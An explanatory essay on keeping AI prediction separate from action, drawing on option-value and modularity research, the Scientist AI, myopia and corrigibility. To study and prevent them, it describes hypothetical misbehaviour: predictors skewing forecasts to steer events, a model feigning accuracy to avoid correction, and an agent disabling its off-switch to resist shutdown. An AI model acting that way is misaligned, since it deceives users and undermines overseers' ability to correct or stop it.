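# The option value of keeping prediction separate from action in AI architectures

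## What separating prediction from action means, and why it might pay

To separate prediction from action, AI developers train one system to answer questions about the world and leave other software to decide what to do with the answers. The alternative is to train a single system to bring about an outcome, so that whatever forecasting it needs develops inside it. Some alignment researchers, who study how to keep AI systems to the purposes their developers intend, favour separation for advanced AI. One reason is safety. Another, closer to economics, is that a system that only predicts can later serve many different agents, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

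The US National Weather Service publishes a chance of rain without advising people how to act on it. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that a 30 percent chance is the probability that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at a particular point over a stated period. Suppose a wedding planner sees that forecast and can rent a tent for $300, but would lose $2,000 if rain fell on guests without one. Renting is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 15 percent, so the planner rents. A house painter who would lose $500 by postponing a job, and $1,000 if rain spoiled the fresh paint, should postpone only above 50 percent, and so goes to work. Both can use the same forecast, and the forecaster doesn't need to know anything about either of them.

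A sprinkler controller can be trained end to end to keep one lawn green. Training then adjusts everything between the sensor readings and the valve based only on the state of that lawn. The controller may end up containing a lot of information about rain, but in a form suited to one soil, one kind of grass and one valve, so a neighbour can't use it to decide whether to hang out the washing.

*Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field* (2023) describes a real controller of roughly this kind, for six almond trees, each with its own small sprinkler and a pair of soil moisture sensors. Its developers used reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that strengthens whatever choices lead to a higher reward. One watering decision a day gives only 365 trials a year, far too few, so they built a simulator of soil moisture, calibrated it on two months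 of readings from the trees, and ran it on ten years of weather data to give the controller enough practice. They also used the simulator's moisture model to check whether the controller's actions were safe. Someone could in principle take out this predictive part and use it for another purpose, though a model calibrated on six almond trees may not work well elsewhere. Most real designs lie somewhere between the forecaster and the lawn controller. The important questions are how much of the prediction a team can detach and what it loses by doing so.

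### Predictors, agents and modules

Here, a *predictor* is a system that answers questions with probabilities or forecasts, and whose training ignores the effects of its answers. An *agent* chooses actions in order to reach an outcome. A *scaffold* is ordinary code around a model that sends it queries, gives it tools and turns its answers into actions. The scaffold around a rain forecaster could be a few lines of code that fetch the chance of rain each morning and open an irrigation valve if it is below 40 percent and the soil is dry. The forecaster is not an agent by itself, but it becomes part of one when combined with this code.

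A predictor can have information about goals without having a goal itself. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, distinguish honestly predicting what agents will do from being an agent that shapes its predictions to influence events. An honest weather forecaster could estimate how many people will cancel a picnic after reading its forecast, without letting that estimate change the chance of rain it reports.

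In a *separated design*, developers train the predictor on its own, and agents use it through a fixed interface. In an *integrated design*, developers train prediction and action together for one outcome. The vocabulary for comparing the two comes from engineering and management research, above all Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's work on the computer industry. A *module* is a part of a design that engineers can change without changing the other parts, as long as it follows the *design rules*, which are the interface and conventions shared by all modules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) calls a module "hidden" when decisions inside it do not affect decisions in other modules, and "visible" when it embodies the design rules that the others depend on.

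The rain forecast has design rules too. It gives a percentage for a particular point and period, and counts at least 0.01 inch as rain. Meteorologists can replace their whole forecasting model overnight, and the wedding planner's threshold of 15 percent will still work, as long as it still rains on about 30 percent of the days that get a 30 percent forecast. But if the Weather Service raised the cut-off to a tenth of an inch, every user would have to reconsider how they use the forecast. The freedom to change what lies behind an interface depends on keeping the interface itself mostly fixed.

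IBM's System/360 computers, from the 1960s, are the standard example of what modular design can lead to. IBM made all its processors run the same programs so that customers could upgrade their machines without rewriting their software. It also divided the system into modules with simple connection points, and other firms began to attach their own devices there without IBM's permission. In a 2023 retrospective on this research, Baldwin counts more than 200 firms that had entered the industry by 1980, 80 percent of which made modules rather than whole systems. Baldwin also accepts the criticism that the original argument that modularity caused this relied on one sample and on the order of events. Still, the episode shows that a usable interface can attract builders whom its owner neither planned for nor wanted, which could be both a benefit and a risk for AI.

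### Why an option can be worth paying for

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take some practical step later, such as building a factory or replacing a component. ("Real" distinguishes it from a financial option on a share.) It is valuable because the holder can wait to see how things turn out and act only if doing so is worthwhile.

Suppose a company can pay $10,000 now for the option to add a new product next year at a cost of $100,000. The product will turn out to be worth either $150,000 or $50,000, with equal chances. A company that committed to the product today would expect to break even, since the average value equals the cost. A company with the option adds the product only if it is worth $150,000, so it has an even chance of gaining $50,000, for an expected gain of $25,000, or $15,000 after the fee. If the two possible values were $180,000 and $20,000, the expected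 gain after the fee would double to $30,000, although the average value would be the same. If they were $110,000 and $90,000, the company would lose an average of $5,000 by buying the option.

An option gains value as the future becomes more uncertain, as long as the uncertainty clears up before the holder has to decide, but it can still cost too much. Baldwin and Clark saw that a modular design gives options of this kind, because designers can put off a decision about one module, or try several versions and keep the best, without changing the rest of the system. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists accommodating future uncertainty as one of three purposes of dividing a design into modules, along with making complexity manageable and letting people work in parallel. Baldwin and Clark also developed a formula for the value of a module, which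 weighs the spread of possible results against the cost of experiments.

Separating prediction from action gives a developer the option to build another agent on the same predictor. In exchange, the developer has to specify and maintain the interface between predictor and agent, and gives up any extra performance an integrated system would have had. The argument for separation is strongest when the developer does not know which agents people will want in three years. There is little reason to separate the two if the predictor will only ever serve one agent.

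### From tool AI to a foundation for agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the idea its best-known early form in May 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on making a future superhuman AI "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be in harmony with what humans want. He objected that the charity had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can take that route, change the settings or ignore the suggestion.

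Karnofsky illustrated the contrast with two short programs. Both first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that scored well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose either final step wherever they can isolate the calculation, and he thought that most existing software already allowed this. A tool in his sense has no motive to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't tell it to maximize anything in the world. This distinguishes it from a dangerous agent locked in a box and made to answer questions.

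Much of the argument was about feedback. Even if a team had a formal proof that its AI was Friendly, and a hundred of the ablest people in the world had checked it, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster on switching the system on above 90 percent, because complex plans tend to fail when nobody can test them and correct course. A tool would let people examine the reasoning and try out a set of goals before they plugged anything into an "agent". Developers would then have the option of building the calculating part now and deciding about the acting part when they know more.

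Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents differs slightly from the one between predictors and agents, because his tool already searches through actions and ranks them by a goal that somebody has supplied. In a sketch from the year before, prediction was one step in a loop that predicted the outcome of each possible action, scored it, and reported the best action found. A pure predictor performs only the prediction step and leaves the search and the goal to the scaffold. The human's role has also changed. Karnofsky's tool hands its result to a person, which keeps someone in charge but makes the process slow, and Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will face pressure to become agents. Recent proposals accept this point from the start. They expect people to build agents and address what those agents should be built on.

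One version of the proposal, popular among independent alignment researchers, is to build "goal-agnostic" systems. A system is goal-agnostic if nobody can correctly describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Proponents present such a system as a more forgiving foundation on which people can easily build other agents. They call it forgiving because developers could build a modest agent, watch it go wrong in some small way, discard it and try again with the same predictor underneath. They would not have to give a powerful optimizer exactly the right goal on the first attempt. They could also use what the predictor has learned about what people mean to help specify the next attempt.

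Yoshua Bengio's research group has developed a more formal version, the Scientist AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a non-agentic system as a "core building block" with three main uses: helping human scientists, checking the actions that other AI agents propose, and supporting research on how to build superhuman AI safely. In a 2026 paper, the group puts any agency the system needs in "explicit, auditable scaffolding code". The predictor helps to check that code's proposed actions by estimating the harm they would do. The group worries that the alternative, training a system on the results of its outputs, can give it goals that its designers never specified and may be unable to detect.

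### Four claims to test

The case for separation bundles together several claims that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Developers can build many agents cheaply on one predictor.
2. The agents lose little performance compared with integrated systems.
3. People can audit the separate parts more easily than a single integrated system.
4. Harm is easier to contain.

Each has to be judged on its own, because success on one does not guarantee success on the next, and the case for separation can fail on any of them.

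Reuse is cheap only if the predictor really is a module. If builders have to retrain it for every new agent because its interface cannot give an answer the agent needs, the option to reuse it has little value. For example, a forecast of the chance of at least 0.01 inch of rain is enough for the wedding planner, but an irrigation system needs to know how much rain will fall, because a hundredth of an inch does little for a lawn. A useful test would compare the cost of the fifth or tenth agent, including all the changes it forces elsewhere, with the cost of training an integrated system for the same job.

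Designers have long disputed the claim about performance. Baldwin traced the records of computer design back to the 1940s and found the same argument at every stage, between designers who wanted the options that modules provide and designers who wanted to integrate everything to make the machine faster. Both positions were reasonable. Training for general accuracy spreads a predictor's limited capacity over all the questions it might get, whereas a lawn controller can devote all of its capacity to the few conditions in which watering makes a difference. The size of the loss will vary by task, and any general argument seems unlikely to settle it.

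Auditability looks like the easiest of the four to grant, because a person can read a scaffold line by line but can't read a neural network that way. How much an auditor learns from the scaffold depends on whether the important decisions are made there. Suppose a scaffold prompts the predictor with "What would an expert gardener do next?" and carries out the answer. The code is clear, but the network does almost all of the planning, so an auditor learns little from reading the code. An auditor would learn much more from a scaffold whose code specifies the system's goals and limits.

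The safety argument and the options argument conflict over containment. The formal result in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues concerns the predictor's own potential misalignment. It does not cover the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor, deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, or deployments in which several predictors interact. Yet the option at issue is the option to build those agents. Proponents of goal-agnostic systems acknowledge that an agent built on such a system need not be goal-agnostic itself, and they regard misuse of a strong predictor as an extreme danger. An interface that lowers the cost of building additional useful agents also lowers the cost of building harmful ones, and IBM's experience suggests that the owner of an interface may have trouble controlling who connects to it.

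The calculation of an option's value also assumes that losses are limited. The company in the example could lose no more than its $10,000 fee, because it was free to walk away from a bad result. Trying several agents and keeping the best is similarly attractive when a failed attempt loses only the money spent on it. But if an agent can do lasting damage before anyone switches it off, the wide spread of possible outcomes that made the option valuable becomes a reason to run fewer experiments.

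## Specifying what the predictor may learn from and do

Engineers who keep prediction separate from action can separate at least four things: the code, the weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts), the training signal and the permissions. One engineer might put the forecasting code in its own file, while another disconnects the forecasting computer from the network. A system can have any one of these separations without the others, as some variations on the sprinkler controller show.

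Suppose the developers write one function called "forecast rain" and another called "set valve", but both call the same neural network. They trained that network to keep the lawn green, and it runs on a computer that can open the valve. Separating the code this way makes the program easier to read, but "forecast rain" still returns whatever number helps keep the lawn green.

If the developers use two networks in one program but train both together on the state of the lawn, someone could copy the forecasting network into another product because its weights are separate, but its forecasts might be badly wrong. If the watering network tends to overwater, training can compensate by making the forecasting network exaggerate the chance of rain. For example, it might report 60 percent on a day with a 40 percent chance, which would benefit the lawn.

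The developers could separate only the training signal by training a single network to predict the next entry in old weather records and in logs of what gardeners did. The program would then control the valve according to the network's prediction of what a gardener would do now. Prediction and action would share the same code, weights and computer, but training would never use the effect of the watering on the lawn.

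Separate permissions are the easiest to arrange. The developers run the original controller, trained end to end, on a computer with no connection to the valve. It displays a recommendation, and the owner turns the tap. Older work on "oracle" AI tried to make a superintelligence safe in roughly this way, by containing it after it was fully formed. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train the system in a way that makes it unlikely to develop preferences.

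Restricting a system's permissions may limit the damage it can do, but doesn't make it a good foundation for other agents, because its recommendations are still tailored to one lawn. To reuse a predictor, a developer needs separate weights, a separate training signal, and a fixed interface.

Separation also comes in degrees. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which can vary. For example, a scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and notes that a small change to training can introduce such a preference. An ordinary classifier has no such preference, but it acquires one if its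 developers give one class double weight.

For instance, if developers count rainy days twice when they train a rain forecaster, it scores best in training by reporting 2*p*/(1 + *p*) when the true chance of rain is *p*. It would report 52 percent when the true chance is 35 percent. That may suit a user who dreads rain, but it would mislead the house painter, who should postpone only above 50 percent, into giving up $500 to avoid an expected loss of $350.

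### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

A system is *myopic* if its developers train or build it to optimize only its present answer, not later effects. In reinforcement learning, developers usually express this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A factor of 0.9 reduces a reward of 100 that is ten steps away to about 35, and a factor of zero reduces it to nothing.

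The alignment researchers Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger discuss agents of this last kind in *Open Problems with Myopia*. Their typical example is an agent that imitates a human and optimizes only how well it is imitating at this moment. It would never give someone a simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate later.

Myopia in this sense limits what a system tries to gain but not how far ahead it can think. A model trained only to answer the present question accurately may have to reason about the next eighty years to predict sea levels in 2100. Conversely, a controller trained to maximize a whole season's harvest may learn only a short-sighted rule such as "water when the soil is dry".

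A myopic training signal also does not guarantee that the resulting model has no long-term aims. A model with a long-term goal could score as well as a model with no goals if it answered accurately in the meantime to avoid being corrected.

Still, ordinary training pushes toward myopia. *Partial Agency*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, explains why. A hypothetical traffic forecaster could exaggerate a storm warning on Monday so that people stay at home on Tuesday, when the empty roads will be easy to predict. The exaggeration adds 2 points to its error on Monday and removes 5 on Tuesday, which reduces its total error by 3 points.

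But gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, works from the error on each answer. It weakens whatever caused the extra error on Monday, but gives little or no credit for Tuesday because it treats Tuesday's traffic as given. Demski calls the quality of each answer a "legitimate" channel from the weights to the score, and the influence of one answer on another question an "illegitimate" one. The system is only partly an agent because training optimizes through the legitimate channel and neglects the illegitimate one. Programmers can produce the same effect deliberately with a *stop-gradient*, an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant during training.

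Demski later decided that this account had conflated two ideas, and separated them in *IID vs Myopia*. In *episodic* training, each question is independent of the answers to earlier ones, so the predictor gains nothing by sacrificing one answer to do better on the next. If developers train the traffic forecaster on a shuffled archive of old traffic records, its warnings cannot empty the roads, so the developers will not learn from this training whether it would exploit an opportunity to do so.

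The opportunity appears once the developers deploy the forecaster and keep retraining it on the results. Gradient descent may still not favor exploiting it, but people also select models. Suppose the developers run ten versions for a month and keep the one with the lowest total error. A version that issues false storm warnings gains 3 points each time it does so, and may well be the one they keep. A specification that covers only the training algorithm would leave out this selection between versions.

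### An agent can be myopic too

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) uses myopia to build an agent that pursues a goal but accepts correction. A goal is *corrigible* if it gives an agent no reason to avoid being shut down or given a new goal by the proper route. Most goals do give such a reason, because an agent can't achieve them once it is shut down.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a task and nothing if a person stops it, and it expects the person to try. It can give up 10 points to unplug the off-switch, which leaves it with 90. Hudson first gives the agent a way to refuse correction without losing points. Refusing now earns it 100 points, so it would get 10 fewer by unplugging the switch.

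Hudson then replaces the reward. For every action, the agent immediately receives the total it could expect under the original goal if it refused correction, whether or not it refuses. It also gets a small bonus, say 1 point, for accepting. Doing the task and accepting correction now earns 101 points, doing the task and refusing earns 100, and unplugging the switch earns at most 91. The discount factor is zero, so later rewards don't affect the agent's choices. It does the task, leaves the switch alone and stops when someone tells it to.

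This agent is myopic, but it still works towards distant consequences just as the original would, because the predicted total already includes them. Hudson proves that under certain conditions it loses no performance before a correction arrives. In a small simulated grid world, an agent with the transformed goal usually disabled only the tile that gave improper shutdown commands and respected the proper one. Four other training set-ups almost never produced that behaviour. In a second grid world, where the agent picked fruit, the transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour, but giving the agent a large reward for accepting updates also worked well. Hudson has not yet tried the method on large language models.

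This design does not separate prediction from action. In Hudson's neural network version, one network both estimates future reward and chooses actions. The estimates are also specific to one goal, so a developer with a different goal could not simply reuse them.

Training may even give the predictor an incentive to mislead. If it predicts the results of five actions, but developers can check only the prediction for the action the agent takes, it can reduce its measured error by making the most predictable action look best. Hudson proposes removing this incentive by making two predictors compete. Myopia alone does not make an agent's internal forecasts honest or useful to anyone else.

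### One query through the Scientist AI

The most detailed specification of a predictor without goals is the Scientist AI, which Bengio's research organization, LawZero, set out in July 2026. Lu and Bengio (2026) illustrate it in *AI Safety* with a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch. Before installation, the system has to estimate whether the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or add a new weakness. Suppose the service is a company's payment system. The numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the specification.

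Before anyone asks about the patch, the developers prepare the training data. They record most sources as *communication acts*, in the form "X said Y", together with the source, place and date. A vendor's announcement that its patch is safe becomes a record that the vendor said so on a certain day. The developers record something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, a proven statement, or the output of a program that someone has run, such as a test suite.

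Recording who said what turns a claim that may be false into a true record, because the vendor did say it. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim, whereas a model trained on "X said Y" records would learn more about the people who make it. The records also handle text that isn't a claim, so a comment in the patch that reads "approve this change immediately" becomes evidence that somebody wrote those words.

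Developers train the *Predictor* on these records to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to different causal explanations of the world and might, for example, favour those with short descriptions. It then gives more weight to the explanations that fit the records well and uses the weighted explanations to answer the question.

Suppose one in five comparable patches has interrupted payments. The vendor calls 95 percent of its harmless patches safe, but also 80 percent of the harmful ones, so its assurance lowers the probability of an interruption only from 20 to 17 percent. If the patch also passes a test suite that passes 90 percent of harmless patches and 30 percent of harmful ones, the probability falls to 7 percent, provided that the suite's mistakes are unrelated to the vendor's. No computer can do this calculation exactly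 for everything in the records, so the Predictor is a neural network that learns to approximate the answer. Its developers must choose a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the true posterior.

The Predictor can reply at once, which Bengio and colleagues compare to intuition, or it can use a second trained component called the *Explainer*. The Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the question, such as "The payment system uses the login library that this patch changes." It may propose a bad argument, but only the Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true. If the Predictor gives this one a probability of 40 percent, and estimates a 25 percent chance of an interruption if the statement is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false, the answer is about 11 percent. The system repeats this with several sets of statements and averages the results.

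During training, whenever a record says that somebody claimed something, the Explainer must include the claim itself among the possible explanations. If the record is "The vendor said the patch is safe", the Explainer must include "The patch is safe", and the Predictor must assign it a probability. Without this rule, a system trained mostly on "X said Y" records might learn to predict what vendors say while learning very little about the patches themselves.

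The Predictor is *stateless*. Its answer depends only on the current query, and it has no memory it can write to between queries, so it can't leave itself a note about today's patch to use tomorrow. If the history matters, the scaffold has to include it in the query, where people can see it.

### Keeping consequences out of the training signal

The central rule, *consequence-invariant training*, restricts how developers may use the effects of a Predictor's answers. Suppose the company installs the patch and the payment system fails. Developers may add the failure to the data for a later training run, as they would any other event, so the next Predictor can learn that such patches are riskier than they looked. But they may not reward or penalize a Predictor for the actual or predicted effects of its answers. The rule also bars them from using those effects to choose between saved versions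 of the model, which closes the loophole in the traffic example.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, swapping their labels should leave training unchanged, except that the labels in the Predictor's answers are swapped too. Otherwise, something in the training must favour one future over the other.

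They illustrate this with a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The Predictor's published chance of an upward move becomes the real chance, as long as it is between 25 and 75 percent. Any forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy alone doesn't stop a Predictor from steering the number. The symmetry restricts this steering, because a consequence-invariant Predictor that gives a 70 percent chance of an upward move at minus 3 must give 30 percent at plus 3. It therefore can't steer towards plus 5, which would require favouring upward moves from both places. It can still steer towards zero, because swapping plus and minus leaves zero unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

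One way to follow the rule is to split the training objective in two. One part scores the Predictor on how well it explains past data, and the other scores the forecasts it makes from those explanations. A stop-gradient between them prevents forecast errors from changing the Predictor's explanations of the past. Bengio and colleagues have not yet shown that this is enough to satisfy their mathematical version of the rule.

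### The scaffold and its guardrail

The scaffold has the goal, in this case to repair the flaw, and proposes the action. It may look things up in a database or run code. However, new documents must go through the "X said Y" conversion before they reach the Predictor, and the results must not train the Predictor to steer events. The scaffold may even get its proposals from another, untrusted AI model.

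Before the scaffold acts, it uses the Predictor as a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an action predicted to multiply the odds of harm by more than a set limit. Suppose the payment system has an 11 percent chance of failing this week if the company installs the patch and a 2 percent chance if it doesn't. Installing the patch multiplies the odds of failure by about six. If the limit is three, the guardrail blocks the patch and the scaffold takes a safer course, perhaps testing the patch on a spare server.

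The rule assumes that doing nothing is safe, but delaying a security patch may not be, because an attacker could use the unpatched flaw in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis of the threshold. Someone also has to decide which harms count, because a guardrail that checks only for payment failures would leave customer records exposed.

### Requirements without an algorithm

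Nobody yet has a complete method for meeting several of these requirements. The whole design depends on converting sources into "X said Y" records, but the 2026 paper gives no finished algorithm for doing so. The conversion must handle sarcasm, second-hand reports and miscopied measurements across an enormous amount of text. There is also no efficient way to approximate the posterior with reliable uncertainty estimates. Bengio and colleagues say that outsiders would struggle to test or certify consequence-invariant training from a model's behaviour alone.

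Another gap is how to handle forecasts that influence events. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking the estimator what would happen if it gave various answers, without rewarding it for any of the outcomes, but they say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. The paper also leaves the design of full agents built on the Predictor for later, so the part needed to turn the option into a product is the least developed. For now, the specification is most useful as a standard to compare real systems against.

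### Goal agnosticism, a definition by behaviour

A goal-agnostic system is defined by the properties of the finished system. The definition comes from *FAQ*, a long set of questions and answers on the subject by an alignment researcher who writes as porby. It rules out unconditional preferences about the outside world and allows only preferences about which output should follow which input. A random sample of the system's behaviour must also have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction.

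The condition about random samples is there because of a hypothetical machine with a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it runs "DevilBot", which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, since what it prefers depends on the switch, but nobody would want one. Porby suggests that a large language model is more like a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which runs DevilBot. That makes it unlikely that someone would run DevilBot by accident, but it gives less protection against someone who searches for that position, and porby accepts that the definition doesn't specify how hard the position must be to find.

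The definition allows a predictor to play chess. Given the opening of a grandmaster's game, a predictor may produce winning moves, and it makes sense to say that the player it is imitating wants to win. Given a different prompt, the predictor no longer imitates that player.

Bengio and colleagues' rules are stricter than Porby's about how developers make the system. Porby cites ordinary language models as examples of useful goal-agnostic systems, because they map text to likely continuations. The same models would fail the first step of the Scientist AI specification, because they learn from raw human writing and may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. The two approaches also call for different evidence. An inspector could check many of the training rules from a developer's code and records, whereas goal agnosticism is a claim about how a system would behave across a vast range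 of inputs, most of which nobody will ever try.

### A checklist

These questions combine the two approaches into a practical test of whether a system counts as a separated design:

1. **Can the effects of an answer change the score of the model that gave it?** Look for rewards, user ratings and the selection of versions by their results after deployment. If any of these apply, the training signal is not separate.
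2. **Does training an agent change the predictor's weights?** If it does, the developer has made a new, integrated system, even if the original predictor still exists somewhere.
3. **Could another team build an agent for a different purpose using only the interface?** If they would have to retrain the predictor first, it is not yet a module.
4. **What does the predictor treat as fact?** A system that learns claims and observations in the same form may repeat what people say when a user wants to know what is true.
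5. **What can the predictor do besides answer?** It should not be able to send messages, run code or keep notes between queries. The scaffold can do these things where the task requires them.
6. **Where are the goals?** They should be in the scaffold's code. The scaffold that asks what an expert gardener would do fails here.

A system that fails either of the first two questions is not a separated design, even if its code is well organized. The other questions are more a matter of degree. The soil moisture simulator for the almond trees passes the first question because its developers did not calibrate it on how well the controller watered the trees, but it is weaker on the third.

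## Mapping the dependencies between the predictor and the agents

Agents built on a predictor may depend on more than its interface, even when that interface is clear. Engineers can check for these dependencies with a *design structure matrix*, a square table that lists the same parts down the side and along the top. A mark in a cell means that the row's part depends on the column's part, so changing the second may force a change to the first. In *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2007) used a program to fill in such tables for software, with a mark wherever code in one file called a function in another.

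### Six parts and a feedback loop

Suppose a rain forecaster serves four agents: a sprinkler controller, a program that rents tents for a wedding planner, a scheduler for a house painter's jobs, and a program that decides whether to cancel a school's sports day. With the interface, which defines what a forecast means, the system has six parts, so a table of the dependencies between them has 36 cells. In a strictly separated design, the forecaster and the agents depend only on the interface, which fills five cells. By convention, each part also depends on itself, which fills six more, for a total of 11.

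Suppose the forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain when the true chance is 40 percent. The sprinkler should run when the soil is dry and the chance of rain is below 40 percent. Because the forecasts are too high, the lawn gets too little water, so the sprinkler's developers raise the cut-off to 50 percent. This works until the meteorologists fix the forecaster, after which the sprinkler often runs just before it rains. Nobody changed the interface, but the sprinkler had come to depend on the forecaster's error. If all four agents have adapted in this way, four more cells fill up, making 15.

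The forecaster's developers then start retraining it every month on records of how the agents' decisions turned out. The forecaster now depends on all four agents, which adds another four marks. There are also indirect dependencies. If the school rewrites its program, the records change, the retrained forecaster changes with them, and the sprinkler's cut-off may be wrong again. Every agent can now upset every other agent, which fills 12 more cells and brings the total to 31. In this table, X is a direct dependency and o an indirect one:

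| | Interface | Forecaster | Sprinkler | Tents | Painter | School |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interface** | X | | | | | |
| **Forecaster** | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| **Sprinkler** | X | X | X | o | o | o |
| **Tents** | X | X | o | X | o | o |
| **Painter** | X | X | o | o | X | o |
| **School** | X | X | o | o | o | X |

In a large system, a computer finds the indirect links. It writes 1 for each mark and 0 for each empty cell, then multiplies the matrix by itself. Any cell above zero in the result indicates a two-step chain, and further multiplications find longer chains. The *propagation cost* is the share of all cells that are filled once the computer has included every chain. Multiplying it by the number of parts gives the average number of parts, including the changed one, that a team may have to recheck after a change.

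| Design | Full cells | Propagation cost | Parts to recheck, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster and agents depend only on the interface | 11 of 36 | 31% | 1.8 |
| Agents also rely on the forecaster's behaviour | 15 of 36 | 42% | 2.5 |
| Agents' results also feed into its training | 31 of 36 | 86% | 5.2 |
| Everything depends on everything | 36 of 36 | 100% | 6 |

The feedback loop undoes most of the separation, but it requires two leaks. If the agents relied only on the interface, feeding their results into training would also give 15 full cells, because a change to the school's program could affect the forecaster but would spread no further. A team that can prevent only one leak can therefore still avoid most of the damage, either by stopping its agents from adapting to the predictor or by keeping their results out of its training. The damage also depends on how many agents are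 in the loop. If only the school's results went into training, 19 cells would be full, or 53 percent.

Consequence-invariant training does not remove this dependency, because developers may still include records of what happened in the next predictor's training data. A change to one agent can alter those records and thereby change the predictor that the other agents use.

### Coupling and change in real software

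A high propagation cost matters only if it makes a system harder to change in practice. MacCormack and colleagues tested this on a commercial software product through six major releases over about 15 years. The product grew from 156 source files to 2,756 in that time. For each file, they counted how many others it depended on, directly or indirectly, and how many depended on it. They also checked what happened to the file in the next release.

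"Core" files, which scored high on both counts, were much more likely to survive. Between the second and third releases, the programmers kept 148 of 189 core files but only 1 of 24 files that scored low on both. Having many dependents seemed to matter most, which fits the intuition that a file is hard to replace when others rely on it. A predictor is similarly hard to replace once several agents have adapted to its behaviour.

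Core files also needed more upkeep. The researchers looked for old files that acquired new links to other old files, a sign of repairs rather than new features. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of this in the last release at 52 percent for a core file and less than 2 percent for a file with few links. Files added in later releases had fewer links than existing files, so early decisions about the core lasted a long time.

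This evidence comes from one product, and core files may survive simply because they are important. MacCormack and colleagues reply that designers have more reason to replace important files with better ones. Their reply is inconclusive because programmers can also improve a file without replacing it, and the study did not look at changes inside files.

Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014) later applied the method to 1,286 releases of 17 applications in *Hidden Structure*. They found that most had one large core, a group of files that all depend on one another directly or indirectly. In the example above, the forecaster and its four agents become such a group once the loop closes. In an early version of the Mozilla web browser, the core contained a third of the files. Core files were often scattered across many folders, so even a system's architects could have trouble spotting them. The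 size of the core varied widely between programs that did the same job, which suggests that designers have a real choice about it.

### Modules with boundaries in the wrong place

Dividing a system into more modules can make it worse if the boundaries separate parts that need to change together. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, give the example of Intel's Itanium chip, whose modules were designed by separate groups of engineers. When the team first put the modules together in 1996, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later, engineers who sped up slow signals in one module kept disrupting the timing in others, and a single change could affect the work of several hundred people.

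Ethiraj and Levinthal studied the problem with a simulation. Each design consisted of 30 yes-or-no choices in five groups, with many links within each group and a few between groups. The simulated designers were not given these groups, and divided the choices into anywhere from one module to 30. In each round, the simulation tested reversing one choice in every module, and kept the change if it improved that module's own score, even if it lowered another module's score.

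On a scale where a random design scores about 0.5, designs with the correct five modules averaged 0.680 after 100 rounds. Designs with a single module reached 0.663, and caught up when given 1,000 rounds. But designs with 30 modules fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575, because improvements in one module kept making others worse. Small errors in the number of modules did little harm, since designs with three or six worked about as well as those with five.

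The result reversed when the simulated firms could only copy whole modules from one another, without adjusting them, and too many modules then did less harm than too few. When the firms could both copy and adjust, very fine divisions were again the worst. AI developers do both, since they put new models behind old interfaces and keep adjusting prompts, tools and weights. A team unsure where the natural boundaries lie should therefore start with fewer, larger modules. The simulation may exaggerate the danger, though, because the simulated designers could never redraw a bad boundary.

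### Entanglement in machine learning

Machine learning creates dependencies that, unlike function calls, are not written in the code. A trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one input, or retraining the model to improve one kind of answer, can change many other answers. In 2015, D. Sculley and other engineers at Google summed this up as "changing anything changes everything" and called it *entanglement*.

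Scaffolds can become entangled with models too. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, describes how developers adapt scaffolds (also called harnesses) to particular models. OpenAI's Codex has separate prompts for different models, and OpenHands, an open-source agent that works with models from several companies, gives them different sets of tools. Prompts tuned to one model often don't help another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that when prompts optimized for each of 11 models were tried on the other ten, accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 percent.

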